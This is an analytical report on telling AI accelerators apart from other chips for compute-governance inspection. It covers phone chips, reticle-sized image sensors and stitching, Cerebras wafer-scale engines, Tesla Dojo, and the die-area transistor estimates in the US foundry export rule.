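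All the processor dies in these laptops are far smaller than 600 mm². A rule that required HBM as well as 2.5D packaging would exclude these processors and Apple's chips. Without the HBM requirement, an inspector would have to exempt Intel's laptop lines by name or accept millions of false positives.

### Phone processors

An inspector can't identify accelerators by manufacturing process alone, because phone makers also buy leading-edge chips in enormous numbers and often adopt a new process before accelerator designers do. But the main processor die in a high-end phone usually measures only about 100 to 130 mm². At 104 mm², more than 600 fit on a wafer.

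A phone has to run on a small battery and shed heat without a fan, so it would get little use from a die the size of the one in the RTX 5090, a card that can draw 575 watts. Small dies also have higher yields, which helps phone makers adopt a new process while defects are still common.

Ordinary phone processors have small dies, and their memory often sits on top of the processor package, where it needs no interposer, so neither die size nor 2.5D packaging flags them. Lowering the size threshold to catch accelerators built from small chiplets would also flag many phone processors. For example, a threshold low enough to flag the 115 mm² GPU chiplets in AMD's MI300X would also flag Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite, which is about 124 mm².

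## Image sensors larger than the reticle limit

An image sensor is the chip in a camera that turns light into digital data. Its surface is a grid of pixels, each with a photodiode that builds up charge when light hits it. Phone sensors are small, but the sensors in many professional cameras are larger than an H100 die, and a few medical and scientific sensors take up most of a wafer. A die-size marker would flag all these large sensors unless it also included the manufacturing process.

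### Why optics fix the size of the chip

A lens projects a circular image, and the sensor has to fit inside it. A sensor too large for the circle would have dark corners, while one much too small would record only the middle of the scene. The usual professional format, called full frame, measures 36 by 24 mm. That is the size of a frame of 35 mm film, so photographers can keep using lenses designed for film cameras. The image area is

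36 × 24 = 864 mm²

Finer manufacturing makes a processor smaller, but a full-frame sensor stays the same size and gains pixels. Canon (2025) announced a full-frame sensor with 410 megapixels, about 20 times as many as its top full-frame cameras had in 2010. Each pixel is about 1.45 micrometres wide. Smaller pixels collect less light, so the black-and-white version can combine four neighbouring pixels into one to work better in the dark.

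At 864 mm², a full-frame sensor is only slightly over the 858 mm² reticle limit, but its 36 mm length is a bigger problem because the reticle field is only 26 by 33 mm. Some sensors with areas below the limit don't fit either. According to Vision Systems Design's *Sony to Release New High Speed, High Resolution Sensor* (2025), Sony's IMX927, a square sensor for industrial cameras, has a diagonal of 39.7 mm. Its area is therefore about 788 mm², but its sides are about 28 mm long, which makes it too wide for the field.

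Medium-format cameras have larger sensors. The Leica S (Typ 007) has a 30 by 45 mm sensor (1,350 mm²), and Hasselblad, Phase One and Pentax models have 33 by 44 mm sensors (1,452 mm²), according to What Digital Camera's *Leica S (Typ 007) review*. The larger format is 1.7 times the reticle limit.

These figures cover only the area that records the image. The die also needs circuits around the edge to control the pixels and read them out. STMicroelectronics made a sensor for Big Sky, a film camera built for the giant screen at the Sphere in Las Vegas. The die measures 99.2 by 83.1 mm, or about 8,240 mm². It has 316 million pixels, each 4.3 µm wide, which cover

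316 million × (0.0043 mm)² ≈ 5,840 mm²

The other 29% of the die is available for circuits and margins.

Ordinary lenses can't focus X-rays, so a hospital can't shrink the image of a chest or a breast onto a small chip. An X-ray detector therefore has to be about as large as the body part it images, and manufacturers either make it as one piece or tile several smaller detectors together.

### How stitching joins exposures into one chip

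Most makers of very large sensors use stitching, which joins several exposures into one continuous circuit. According to Harvest Imaging, the site of the sensor engineer Albert Theuwissen, designers normally assemble a chip's parts into one layout before sending it to the mask shop. For a stitched sensor, they instead put the parts on the reticle as separate blocks. One block holds pixels, and others hold the circuits for the four edges and the corners.

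The lithography machine then builds up each layer of the sensor in steps:

1. Movable blades cover the reticle except for one block, such as the top-left corner.
2. The machine projects that block onto the light-sensitive coating on the wafer.
3. The wafer moves by exactly the width or height of the block, and the blades uncover the next one.
4. The machine exposes the new block against the edge of the previous one, so that the wires on both sides meet.
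5. It repeats the pixel block as many times as the sensor needs, then finishes the remaining edges and corners.

Six copies of a pixel block in two rows of three, for example, make a sensor much larger than the exposure field. Only the wafer and the customer's budget limit the final size. The blocks can't work on their own, because each relies on wires that continue into its neighbours. The joins between blocks have to line up in every layer that crosses them, and a simple sensor process has 30 or more layers.

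Stitching takes extra machine time, and Harvest Imaging (2016) reports that most chip factories would rather avoid it. Designers would like to fill one reticle with pixels and put the edge circuits on a second, because this leaves fewer joins in the picture. But the factory would have to swap reticles while exposing a wafer, and the customer would have to pay for another set of reticles. Factories that offer stitching usually fit everything on one reticle and join blocks in only one direction.

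Image sensors are better suited than most processors to stitching, which joins several exposure fields into one large chip. A sensor's pixels repeat, so one block of the design can be reused across the whole pixel array, and its wires are coarse enough to tolerate small errors where the fields meet. Makers of wafer-scale processors also run wires between exposure fields, but few other processor companies do.

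Sensors also survive defects that would ruin a processor. In 2010, Canon made a sensor of 202 by 205 mm, about the largest square that fits on a 300 mm wafer. With the earlier yield formula and the same illustrative defect rate of 0.1 per square centimetre, the chance of making one without a flaw is

e^(−414 × 0.1) ≈ 10⁻¹⁸

or one in a billion billion. A sensor that size is practical only because a camera can fill in a dead pixel from its neighbours. Even so, Canon (2010) credited an exceptionally clean factory with keeping imperfections low.

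### Machines with a larger exposure field

In 2016, Theuwissen wrote that makers stitched all sensors of full-frame size or larger. That is no longer a safe assumption. Canon sells a lithography machine, the FPA-6300ESW, with a field of 33 by 42.2 mm, which can print a full-frame sensor in one exposure. It takes a standard reticle but shrinks the pattern by a factor of 3.125 instead of 4:

(104 ÷ 3.125) × (132 ÷ 3.125) ≈ 33 × 42 mm

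The reticle limit of 858 mm² therefore applies to the machines that make accelerators, but not to every lithography machine. Machines with a larger field print less fine detail. The FPA-6300ESW can print features down to 130 nm, while the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for leading-edge processors reach about 13 nm. YMCinema's *Canon Introduces a New Lithography System to Produce Full-Frame CMOS Sensors* (2023) describes another Canon machine with a field of 50 by 50 mm, large enough for medium-format sensors, but a resolution of only 500 nm.

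An accelerator designer couldn't use these machines to print the fine layers of a larger die. Because these machines exist, an inspector can't treat a die above 858 mm² as proof of stitching, and such a die is more likely to be a sensor than an accelerator.

### Areas and manufacturing processes

*A High-Speed Back-Illuminated Stacked CMOS Image Sensor* (Okada, Uemura and colleagues, 2021) describes a full-frame Sony sensor with 50.1 million pixels, each 4.16 µm wide, which together cover about 867 mm². The sensor has a 90 nm pixel chip on top of a 40 nm logic chip. Sony's Alpha 1 camera probably uses this sensor, according to YMCinema's *Sony Aims for High-Speed Imaging of Large Sensors* (2021).

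Medium-format makers publish less about their sensors. Leica hasn't named the supplier of the S sensor, but What Digital Camera suspects CMOSIS, a Belgian company that designed the full-frame sensor in the Leica M. Electronic Specifier reports that the M sensor uses a 110/90 nm process from STMicroelectronics. The S sensor may use the same or a similar process.

DynAMITe, an X-ray detector that a British research consortium designed for medical imaging, is about 128 mm on each side and uses a 180 nm process. Canon's wafer-sized sensor uses an even older 250 nm process and has only 1.6 million pixels (Takahashi, Yamashita and colleagues, 2011). Its pixels are up to 160 µm wide, which lets it film in about half the light of a moonlit night. Canon suggested using it to record the night sky and nocturnal animals.

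| Sensor | Use | Area | Process | 600 mm² test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony, 50.1 megapixels | Full-frame camera | 867 mm² (pixels only) | 90 nm pixels, 40 nm logic | Passes |
| Leica S | Medium-format camera | 1,350 mm² (image area) | Unpublished; perhaps 110/90 nm | Passes |
| STMicroelectronics Big Sky | Cinema | 8,240 mm² | Unpublished | Passes |
| DynAMITe | Medical X-ray | About 16,400 mm² | 180 nm | Passes |
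| Canon wafer-sized sensor | Night filming, astronomy | 41,410 mm² | 250 nm | Passes |

The largest sensors in the table use the oldest known processes. A pixel 160 µm wide has plenty of room for a few large transistors, so Canon would have gained little from making them smaller.

Very large sensors also sell in tiny numbers. STMicroelectronics fits only four Big Sky dies on a wafer and has described the project as complex, low-volume work. Within this class, camera sensors are the most likely to affect an inspector's count.

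### Stacked sensors

The Sony sensor in the table has two layers of silicon because pixels and logic need different processes. Oike (2021), in *Evolving Image Sensor Architecture through Stacking Devices*, explains that pixels need transistors that leak very little current, because leakage current produces a signal that looks like light. Pixels need only three or four layers of metal wiring, while logic circuits need about ten, with low resistance. Putting both on one wafer requires a compromise between these processes, and the logic takes up space beside the pixels.

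To make a stacked sensor, the manufacturer builds the pixels on one wafer and the logic on another, then bonds the wafers face to face, fusing copper pads on one to matching pads on the other. It then thins the pixel wafer from the back so that light can reach the photodiodes, and saws through both wafers at once.

This method allows far more connections than would fit around a chip's edge. Carman (2025), in *ISSCC*, describes a full-frame Sony sensor with 25.2 million pixels and 50.4 million copper connections, two per pixel. Each pixel has its own converter underneath that turns its signal into a number, so the camera can capture every pixel at the same moment. Most sensors read one row after another, which distorts fast-moving objects. Image Sensors World's *Sony's global shutter image sensor in JSSC* (2026) gives the spacing between connections as 3 µm, compared with 45 µm on the interposer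 of Xilinx's first multi-die FPGA.

A stacked sensor has dense connections but no interposer. Its two dies sit one on top of the other, so signals pass straight from pixel to logic rather than sideways between neighbouring dies. Both dies contain working circuits, and neither exists mainly to connect other dies. An interposer marker therefore wouldn't flag the sensor, provided that the rule defined 2.5D packaging by side-by-side placement rather than connection density.

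Another way of stacking looks more like 2.5D packaging. Oike describes a cinema sensor in which Sony attached separate 65 nm logic chips to a larger 90 nm pixel chip, using about 38,000 tiny solder contacts. An inspector who saw the small dies side by side on a larger one could mistake the pixel chip for an interposer. The inspector could tell the difference by looking at the pixel chip's other face, which has to be open to light.

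Some stacked phone sensors also contain memory. Oike shows one in which a layer of DRAM between the pixels and the logic stores frames for slow-motion video. The DRAM holds 1 gigabit (0.125 GB), so even a very low threshold on memory capacity would separate the sensor from an accelerator with HBM.

Bonding whole wafers requires both dies to have the same outline, even if the logic needs less space. A stacked full-frame sensor therefore has two dies above the 600 mm² threshold, and the lower one comes from an ordinary logic wafer. An inspector who visited the logic factory before bonding would see very large dies with no pixels, colour filters or lenses.

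### Plans for finer logic

Sensor makers have been moving their logic wafers to finer processes, mostly for phones, where saving power matters more. *A 40/22nm 200MP Stacked CMOS Image Sensor with 0.61µm Pixel* (Uchiyama, Park and colleagues) reports that OmniVision halved the power used by a phone sensor's digital circuits by moving them from 40 nm to 22 nm. Image Sensors World's *Samsung Presents its 65/14nm Stacked FinFET Sensor* (2020) reports that moving from 28 nm to 14 nm cut power by 29%.

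The change has been slower than one might have expected. TechInsights (2017) predicted that logic for stacked sensors would keep moving towards the most advanced processes, while pixel wafers had settled at 90 and 65 nm. AnandTech's *Samsung Foundry’s New 17nm Node* describes a later Samsung process that combines 14 nm transistors with 28 nm wiring to save money. Its first application was sensor logic, which didn't need maximum density.

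The next big step may come from a joint venture between Sony and TSMC, which signed a binding agreement on 11 August 2026 to set it up in Koshi, Japan. According to the release reproduced in Design And Reuse's *Sony Semiconductor Solutions and TSMC Agreed to Establish Joint Venture*, the plant will make smartphone sensors with "advanced manufacturing process technology" from 2029. Sony plans to contribute about 465 billion yen in cash and assets, and TSMC about 282 billion yen in cash. The release doesn't name a process, and "advanced" could mean advanced for an image sensor, which would include processes far older than the 5 nm class.

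Sony also has a reason to want more computing power in its sensors. Oike describes an "intelligent vision sensor" whose logic chip runs a small neural network, so that a shop camera can count visitors without sending pictures anywhere. Finer transistors would let such a chip run larger models on the same power. The chip wouldn't be an AI accelerator as defined here, because it works inside a camera rather than in a data centre.

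### Whether a node condition excludes every image sensor

A marker restricted to leading-edge wafers would exclude every sensor in the table with a known process. The most advanced of these processes, the 40 nm one used for Sony's logic chip, is many generations older than the 5 nm class. The Leica and Big Sky sensors would almost certainly be excluded too, since light-sensing pixels gain little from leading-edge transistors.

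Phone sensors wouldn't cause false positives even if their logic moved to 5 nm, because they are too small. OmniVision's 200-megapixel sensor has a pixel area of about 74 mm², and Samsung's 14 nm design is smaller still. A sensor would need a large optical format to pass the 600 mm² test and leading-edge logic to meet the node condition.

This result would no longer hold if a company bonded a full-frame pixel wafer to a leading-edge logic wafer. The logic die would then be over 864 mm² and come from the same kind of production line as accelerators. If TSMC supplied the logic wafers, the dies and accelerators could come from the same factory. ChannelNews' *Sony’s Image Sensor Shipments Cross 20bn* reports that Sony was already testing logic wafers from TSMC for stacking at its own plant, though not for any particular camera format.

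Such a sensor would be expensive. The logic die would be too long for a standard field, so the manufacturer would have to stitch it at leading-edge precision or design two halves that don't connect across the join. The manufacturer would also pay for more than 864 mm² of leading-edge silicon under each sensor, even if the circuits didn't fill it. Attaching a few small logic chips to the pixel chip, as Sony did for its cinema sensor, would avoid most of that cost and keep each leading-edge die below 600 mm².

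## Wafer-scale engines, which are AI processors without an interposer

The Wafer-Scale Engine is an AI accelerator the size of a dinner plate. The California company Cerebras designed it to train and run AI models, so a marker that flags it is correct. It is a useful test of the markers because it has no interposer or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and because its die size depends on what an inspector treats as the edge of the die.

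Cerebras (2026) announced the current version, the WSE-3 Turbo, on 18 August and planned to ship the first systems by the end of September. The engine measures 46,225 mm², about 57 times the area of an H100 die. It has 4 trillion transistors and 900,000 active cores, and TSMC makes it on a 5 nm process. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) reports that it is the WSE-3 from 2024 running at about twice the clock speed.

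Most accelerators keep an AI model in HBM beside the processor. The WSE-3 Turbo instead has 44 GB of SRAM, a faster type of memory, spread among its cores. This gives it about 43,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 8 TB/s for Nvidia's B200. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, and 44 GB is little more than the 36 GB in a single HBM3E stack. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that Cerebras therefore splits a 70-billion-parameter model across four wafers.

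### How 84 exposures become one processor

TSMC prints the same pattern 84 times on an ordinary 300 mm wafer, in a grid of 12 by 7. On most wafers, the lanes between the printed fields hold test structures until a saw cuts through them. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* explains that Cerebras and TSMC instead used exposures that overlap the lanes to run metal wires across them. This is a form of stitching, which makers of large image sensors also use. The wires are less than a millimetre long, so a signal needs far less energy to cross between fields than to reach another package.

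According to steve.blog's *Cerebras AI Wafer* (2026), each field has its own clock, and the fields connect only through the upper layers of metal. Because those layers are added last, an inspector partway through production would see what looked like 84 separate processors.

Every field has to be identical so that the wires leaving one meet the wires entering the next. Xie and colleagues point out that this makes external links expensive to add. Any link circuits Cerebras added for the edge of the wafer would also appear in the middle, where they would be useless. The WSE-3 Turbo can move only 300 GB/s on or off the wafer, a third of the 900 GB/s that the B200's NVLink carries in each direction.

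### Spare cores instead of perfect wafers

A processor this large can't depend on having no defects. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) gives a reported defect rate for TSMC's 5 nm process of 0.1 per square centimetre, the same as the illustrative rate in the earlier yield examples. At that rate, an average 462 cm² engine has about 46 defects. Cerebras limits the damage by making each core only about 0.05 mm². If every defect disables a different core, the total loss is

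46 × 0.05 ≈ 2.3 mm²

A single defect in an H100 can disable a processing block of up to about 6 mm².

Of the wafer's 970,000 cores, 70,000 are inactive. That is far more than 46 defects would seem to require, probably because a spare can only replace a core close to it. In the first generation, a nearby spare replaced each faulty core, and spare links connected the spare to the other cores, so programs could use the cores as a complete grid.

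Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras also orders new masks for the upper metal layers of each batch, to route wires around faulty cores. Nearly all the wafers are good enough to use, but the extra masks add considerably to the cost. Because the upper layers change from batch to batch, an inspector comparing a wafer with a reference image would have to rely on the lower ones.

### What each marker would find

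Cutting away the rounded sides of the wafer leaves a square of about 215 mm on each side. Measured after cutting, the whole square is a single die, 77 times the 600 mm² threshold. But an inspector who measured one exposure field, including its share of the lanes, would get

46,225 ÷ 84 ≈ 550 mm²

Lal's *Cerebras WSE-3* gives the exposure field as 17 by 30 mm, or 510 mm². Both figures are below the threshold, so a rule based on exposure-field size would not flag the wafer, though one based on diced area would.

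An inspector could easily mistake each field on a Cerebras wafer for a separate die, because the spacing of the lanes between fields is normally a good guide to die size, and the field edges are visible as coloured lines even on the finished wafer. To avoid this error, a die-size rule should treat all fields joined by working circuits as one die. The inspector could check for wires across the lanes or watch where the saw cuts.

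A rule that dismisses every die above 858 mm² as an image sensor would also miss the wafer-scale engine. The engine can be told apart by its 5 nm process, which none of the large sensors with a known process use.

| Test | Measurement for the WSE-3 Turbo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diced die of at least 600 mm² | 46,225 mm² | Flagged |
| Exposure field of at least 600 mm² | About 510 to 550 mm² | Missed |
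| Large diced die on a leading-edge node | 46,225 mm², 5 nm | Flagged |
| Interposer or silicon bridge | None | Missed |
| HBM | None | Missed |

The engine doesn't need an interposer because it has no separate dies to join. According to its share prospectus (Cerebras, 2026), TSMC makes the wafers, and the packaging company ASE adds redistribution layers, which are thin layers of wiring that move the electrical contacts to where the package needs them. Cerebras then completes the packaging at its own plant in Sunnyvale, California. An inspector who watched only TSMC's CoWoS lines would miss the engine because it doesn't pass through them.

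The engine would still be easy to recognize at the Sunnyvale plant by the flexible connector between the wafer and its circuit board. The two expand by different amounts as they heat up, and a rigid joint could crack the silicon. The customer's name would also identify the wafer earlier, at the fab, because Cerebras, an approved designer under the US foundry rule, sells no other kind of processor.

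A rule that required both 2.5D packaging and HBM would work well for excluding server processors but would miss every Cerebras engine. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on top of the wafer for its CS-6 system, two generations after the current CS-4. A rule that looked only for HBM beside a processor could miss that design too.

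### How many GPUs one wafer should count as

Recording the engine as one accelerator would make it equal to a single GPU. Nvidia's B300 is a reasonable comparison because it uses the same process family. If its two dies are as large as the B200's, for which Cerebras gives a total of about 1,600 mm², the engine's area equals that of

46,225 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 29 B300s

Computing power is harder to compare. Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026) advertises 250,000 trillion operations per second, 56 times the B300's speed. But this figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Cerebras hasn't disclosed the WSE-3's speed without skipping. Xie and colleagues calculate it from the company's assumption that seven of every eight values are zero. The same correction for the Turbo gives

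250,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 31,000 trillion operations per second

An older figure supports a correction of about this size. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* put the WSE-2 at 7,500 trillion operations per second, a tenth of the advertised 75,000 trillion.

The advertised comparison implies about 4,500 trillion for the B300, which assumes that half of the values are zero. Without skipping, the B300 reaches about 2,250 trillion, so one engine has the computing power of

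31,000 ÷ 2,250 ≈ 14 B300s

These are 16-bit operations. Companies often run trained models with 4-bit numbers, and Xie and colleagues put the B300's speed at that precision at 13,500 trillion operations per second. The WSE-3 is no faster at 8 bits than at 16. If the Turbo is also no faster at 4 bits than at 16, its 4-bit speed equals that of only 2.3 B300s, or slightly less than that of one of Nvidia's newer Rubin accelerators.

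| Measure | WSE-3 Turbo | B300 | B300s per engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Silicon area | 46,225 mm² | About 1,600 mm² | 29 |
| Advertised 16-bit speed | 250,000 trillion | About 4,500 trillion | 56 |
| 16-bit speed without skipping zeros | About 31,000 trillion | About 2,250 trillion | 14 |
| Speed for running 4-bit models | About 31,000 trillion (assumed) | 13,500 trillion | 2.3 |
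| Main memory in the package | 44 GB SRAM | 288 GB HBM | 0.15 |

A conversion of 14 is the most useful for a limit on training, because training relies heavily on 16-bit arithmetic. An inspector should separately record the number of engines, their area, and their speed when no zeros are skipped, so that someone with a different purpose could use another conversion without inspecting the wafers again.

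The WSE-2, WSE-3 and WSE-3 Turbo have the same area, but their 16-bit speeds are about 7,500, 15,600 and 31,000 trillion operations per second, so tracking area alone would miss the growth in computing power. The WSE-3 and WSE-3 Turbo also share a design, so an inspector at the fab probably couldn't tell which of the two a wafer would become.

This could matter under the 16-H100 monitoring limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. At about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second for an H100, the results are

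WSE-3: 15,600 ÷ 990 ≈ 15.8 H100s

WSE-3 Turbo: 31,000 ÷ 990 ≈ 31 H100s

A single WSE-3 would fall just below the limit, but the same chip at twice the clock speed would be well above it. Two WSE-3s working together would also exceed it, so the inspector would need to know how the owner had connected them.

Counting each engine as one chip could greatly understate their computing power. OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 MW of computing capacity from Cerebras by 2028. ServeTheHome lists the WSE-3 at about 27 kW, so 750 MW could power at most 28,000 of them. At seven B300s each, they would equal roughly 190,000 B300s in computing power. The true total would be lower because cooling and other equipment also need power, but a count of 28,000 accelerators would still be far too low.

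### Scientific simulation

Some researchers use Cerebras engines for work unrelated to AI. Rocki, Van Essendelft and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor*, used the first generation to solve a type of equation that appears in simulations of fluid flow. The program divides space into a mesh of points and repeatedly updates each point using its neighbours. Their mesh had

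600 × 595 × 1,536 ≈ 548 million points

The researchers gave each core one column of 1,536 points. This used 357,000 of the engine's 380,000 cores, and each core had to exchange data only with its four neighbors. The engine reached 860 trillion operations per second, about a third of its peak. Ordinary processors usually reach a much smaller share of their peak on these problems because they spend most of their time waiting for data from memory.

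Researchers have since used the engines for seismic processing and molecular dynamics, which *Unstructured Hydrodynamics on Spatial Dataflow Architectures* (2026) describes as work the chip wasn't initially designed for. *Record Acceleration of the Two-Dimensional Ising Model Using High-Performance Wafer Scale Engine* (2024) reports another use of the engines, simulating a simple model of magnetism.

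A wafer-scale engine in a physics laboratory is still not a false positive, because Cerebras designed it mainly for AI and the laboratory could run AI on it by loading different software. The same is true of an H100 in a scientific supercomputer.

An inspector estimating how much computing power companies use for AI might subtract these engines, but the correction would probably be small. Xie and colleagues report that OpenAI accounts for essentially all of Cerebras's $24.6 billion in outstanding orders. But if Cerebras designed a version mainly for simulation, that version would be a false positive, even if its wafer looked almost the same.

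### Tesla's Dojo tile

Tesla built a wafer-sized processor out of separate dies. Evertiq describes the Dojo training tile as a five-by-five array of processor dies on a carrier wafer, joined with TSMC's system-on-wafer packaging, InFO_SoW. Tesla used dies that had already passed testing, so a serious defect in one die didn't ruin a whole tile. Cerebras can't replace part of its wafer, so it needs many spare cores.

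Each Dojo die, called the D1, measures 645 mm² and would meet the 600 mm² test. TechPowerUp, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that TSMC makes it on a 7 nm process, so a marker restricted to leading-edge wafers would miss it. At the packaging plant, an interposer marker would flag the tile if it covered any dense wiring layer between neighbouring dies, but not if it named only CoWoS and silicon bridges.

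The choice of unit matters for Dojo as well. The same newspaper reported that TSMC had 10,000 D1 dies in its production queue for the following year, enough for

10,000 ÷ 25 = 400 tiles

An inspector at the fab would record 10,000 dies, while one at the packaging plant would record 400 devices.

The programme's future is uncertain. TechNews (2026) reports that Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in 2025, after which its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the second generation an evolutionary dead end. On 18 January 2026, Musk announced that Tesla would restart work on Dojo 3, the third generation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Reboots Tesla’s Dojo Chip With Shift to Space-Based AI* describes a new focus on computing in space. In his announcement, Musk didn't say whether Dojo 3 would use a wafer-sized carrier.

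## The US foundry rule that screens chips by estimated transistor count

US export law already uses die area to help identify AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets chip factories estimate how many transistors a chip has from the area of its dies. If the estimate exceeds the rule's limit, the factory must treat the chip as a controlled AI chip unless a trusted designer attests that it isn't one. BIS (2025) issued the rule on 16 January and required companies to comply from 31 January.

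BIS wrote the rule to stop customers from ordering controlled AI chips under a false description, especially on behalf of companies in China. Although the rule wasn't meant for counting accelerators, a foundry that screens orders has much the same problem as an inspector. It has the silicon in hand and must decide what the chip is for without relying on the customer's word.

### From a warning sign to a presumption

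US controls define an advanced AI chip by the speed-times-bits score that also applies to FPGAs and gaming cards. A chip falls into the strictest category, 3A090.a, if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and its score divided by its die area in mm² is at least 5.92. Chips that score below 4,800 are exempt if their makers didn't design or market them for data centres.

A foundry can't determine this score by inspecting a wafer, so in October 2023 BIS gave foundries a warning sign known as Red Flag 19. Before shipping a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, a foundry had to look into who would use it and where.

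BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also reach the controlled scores. The H100's figures support this. It scores about 16,000 with about 80 billion transistors, or 200 per billion, so a smaller chip with the same ratio would reach 4,800 with only

4,800 ÷ 200 = 24 billion transistors

A customer could also order dies just under the 50 billion mark and have another company combine several of them in one package.

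BIS wanted measurements that a foundry could verify. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the company that packages the chip. It may not be allowed to check the design itself, because some contracts forbid foundries from analysing a customer's design file. BIS adds that performance is hard to judge even from the file. Both problems would complicate the design reviews that Scher and Thiergart propose, although a treaty could override the contracts.

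The 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof for logic chips made on a 16/14 nm or newer process, or with transistors that stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. A foundry or an OSAT that exports such a chip must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The presumption doesn't apply to other exporters, such as a company that exports finished laptops.

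The 16/14 nm cut-off is several generations older than the 5 nm class, so the presumption initially covers a very wide range of products. Every recent phone processor falls under it, and the logic layer of Samsung's 14 nm camera sensor apparently does too.

### How a foundry can clear a chip

Under the codified text, foundries and OSATs can overcome the presumption in three ways, one that relies on the designer and two that rely on a transistor count.

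**Designer's attestation.** An approved or authorized designer supplies a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's score is too low for 3A090.a. The US government has vetted the approved designers and publishes their names. Authorized designers haven't been vetted this way, but they must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in BIS's Country Groups A:1 and A:5, most of which are US allies. They can't be located in, or have a parent company in, Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

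The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and attests that the finished package has fewer transistors than the limit.

**OSAT's count.** An approved OSAT packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors. It rises for chips without HBM:

| Date of export | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
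| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | Not stated |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The text lists exports "completed in 2027" and those completed "in 2029 or thereafter", but skips 2028. Read literally, it would return the limit to 30 billion transistors for that year, which BIS can hardly have intended. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction published in February 2025, did not fill the gap. It fixed an error in the licence table, which had omitted the category the rule was about.

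It also reprinted a sentence under which foundries must presume a chip is controlled if its transistor count is *below* the limit. The introduction to the January rule has "exceeding" instead, and the rest of the rule makes sense only with that reading.

Foundries that work for authorized designers must send BIS a quarterly report listing the name and quantity of each product that falls under 3A090.a or that they must presume does. They also fill in a questionnaire about the customer, with questions such as whether the company lacks a website, has ordered more than a firm of its size would need, or is paying too much.

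These reports come close to the production records an inspector would want, but they leave out chips for approved designers. Nvidia, AMD and Alphabet, Google's parent, are all approved, so the reports omit most of the world's accelerators.

### Converting the limits into die area

For each die, BIS defines the approximated transistor count as

count = transistor density of the process × die area in mm²

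The foundry or OSAT then adds up the estimated transistor counts of all the package's logic dies made on a 16/14 nm or newer process. The total excludes HBM's memory dies and ordinary interposers, so the formula doesn't count a large interposer as a large processor.

The density in the formula is the most transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. Real chips have fewer, so the formula usually overestimates their transistor count. BIS accepts this because a chip that passes on the high estimate will also pass on the true count. For borderline cases, the foundry or OSAT may instead use standard software to count the transistors in the design file.

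BIS doesn't list densities for each process. A common outside estimate for TSMC's 5 nm process is 138 million transistors per mm², which is slightly above the 121 to 130 million in Nvidia's B200, as a maximum should be. At that density, the current limit corresponds to

30,000 million ÷ 138 million ≈ 217 mm²

The 3 nm areas in this table use the density of Apple's A17 Pro phone chip, 183 million transistors per mm². The process can fit at least that many, so the true 3 nm limits are somewhat smaller than the areas shown.

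| Limit | Area at 5 nm | Area at 3 nm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 217 mm² | At most 164 mm² |
| 35 billion | 254 mm² | At most 191 mm² |
| 40 billion | 290 mm² | At most 219 mm² |

These areas are all much smaller than a near-reticle die. A 600 mm² die made at 5 nm would have an estimated 83 billion transistors, almost three times the current limit. The die area at which a chip reaches the limit also shrinks with each new process, whereas a fixed die-size threshold would let designers put more computing power into the same area.

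The low limit catches accelerators that a 600 mm² test misses, such as AMD's MI300X. Its eight GPU chiplets alone come to

8 × 115 mm² × 138 million ≈ 127 billion transistors

The rule also covers many other chips. The next table applies the 5 nm density to chips from TSMC's 5 nm family whose makers have published both an area and a transistor count.

| Chip | Die area | Count by the formula | Published count |
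|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVLink switch, H100 generation | 294 mm² | 41 billion | 25.1 billion |
| Nvidia GB203 (RTX 5080) | 378 mm² | 52 billion | 45.6 billion |
| Nvidia GB202 (RTX 5090) | 750 mm² | 104 billion | 92.2 billion |
| Nvidia H100 | 814 mm² | 112 billion | About 80 billion |
| Nvidia NVLink switch, B200 generation | Over 800 mm² | Over 110 billion | 50 billion |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 46,225 mm² | 6,400 billion | 4,000 billion |

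The formula overestimates switches the most, because they have fewer transistors per mm². It overstates the gaming dies' transistor counts by less than 15%, but it gives the newer NVLink switch more than twice its real count. The design-file option exists for borderline cases like the older NVLink switch, whose estimated count exceeds even the 2029 limit although its real count is well under 30 billion.

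Most phone processors fall below the transistor limit. A 124 mm² Snapdragon 8 Elite would have about 23 billion transistors at the A17 Pro's density, although a phone chip that size could approach the limit on a 2 nm process. Mid-range gaming chips, large laptop processors and most server processors are well over it. If BIS had used only the transistor count, a much smaller share of the chips it flagged would have been AI accelerators than under a 600 mm² die-area test.

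### Small accelerators under the limit

BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip under the limit is an advanced AI chip. That is a fair description of the accelerators that large companies sell today, but a designer who wanted to avoid the rule could do better. With the H100's ratio of 200 points per billion transistors, a chip with 29 billion would score

29 × 200 = 5,800

which is well over the 4,800 at which controls apply. It would have the speed of about a third of an H100, and the designer could put several on one circuit board. The rule adds up the dies in a package but not the packages on a board.

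Such a chip would be awkward to use for training, but still worth making for a company that couldn't buy anything better.

### Tomahawk 4

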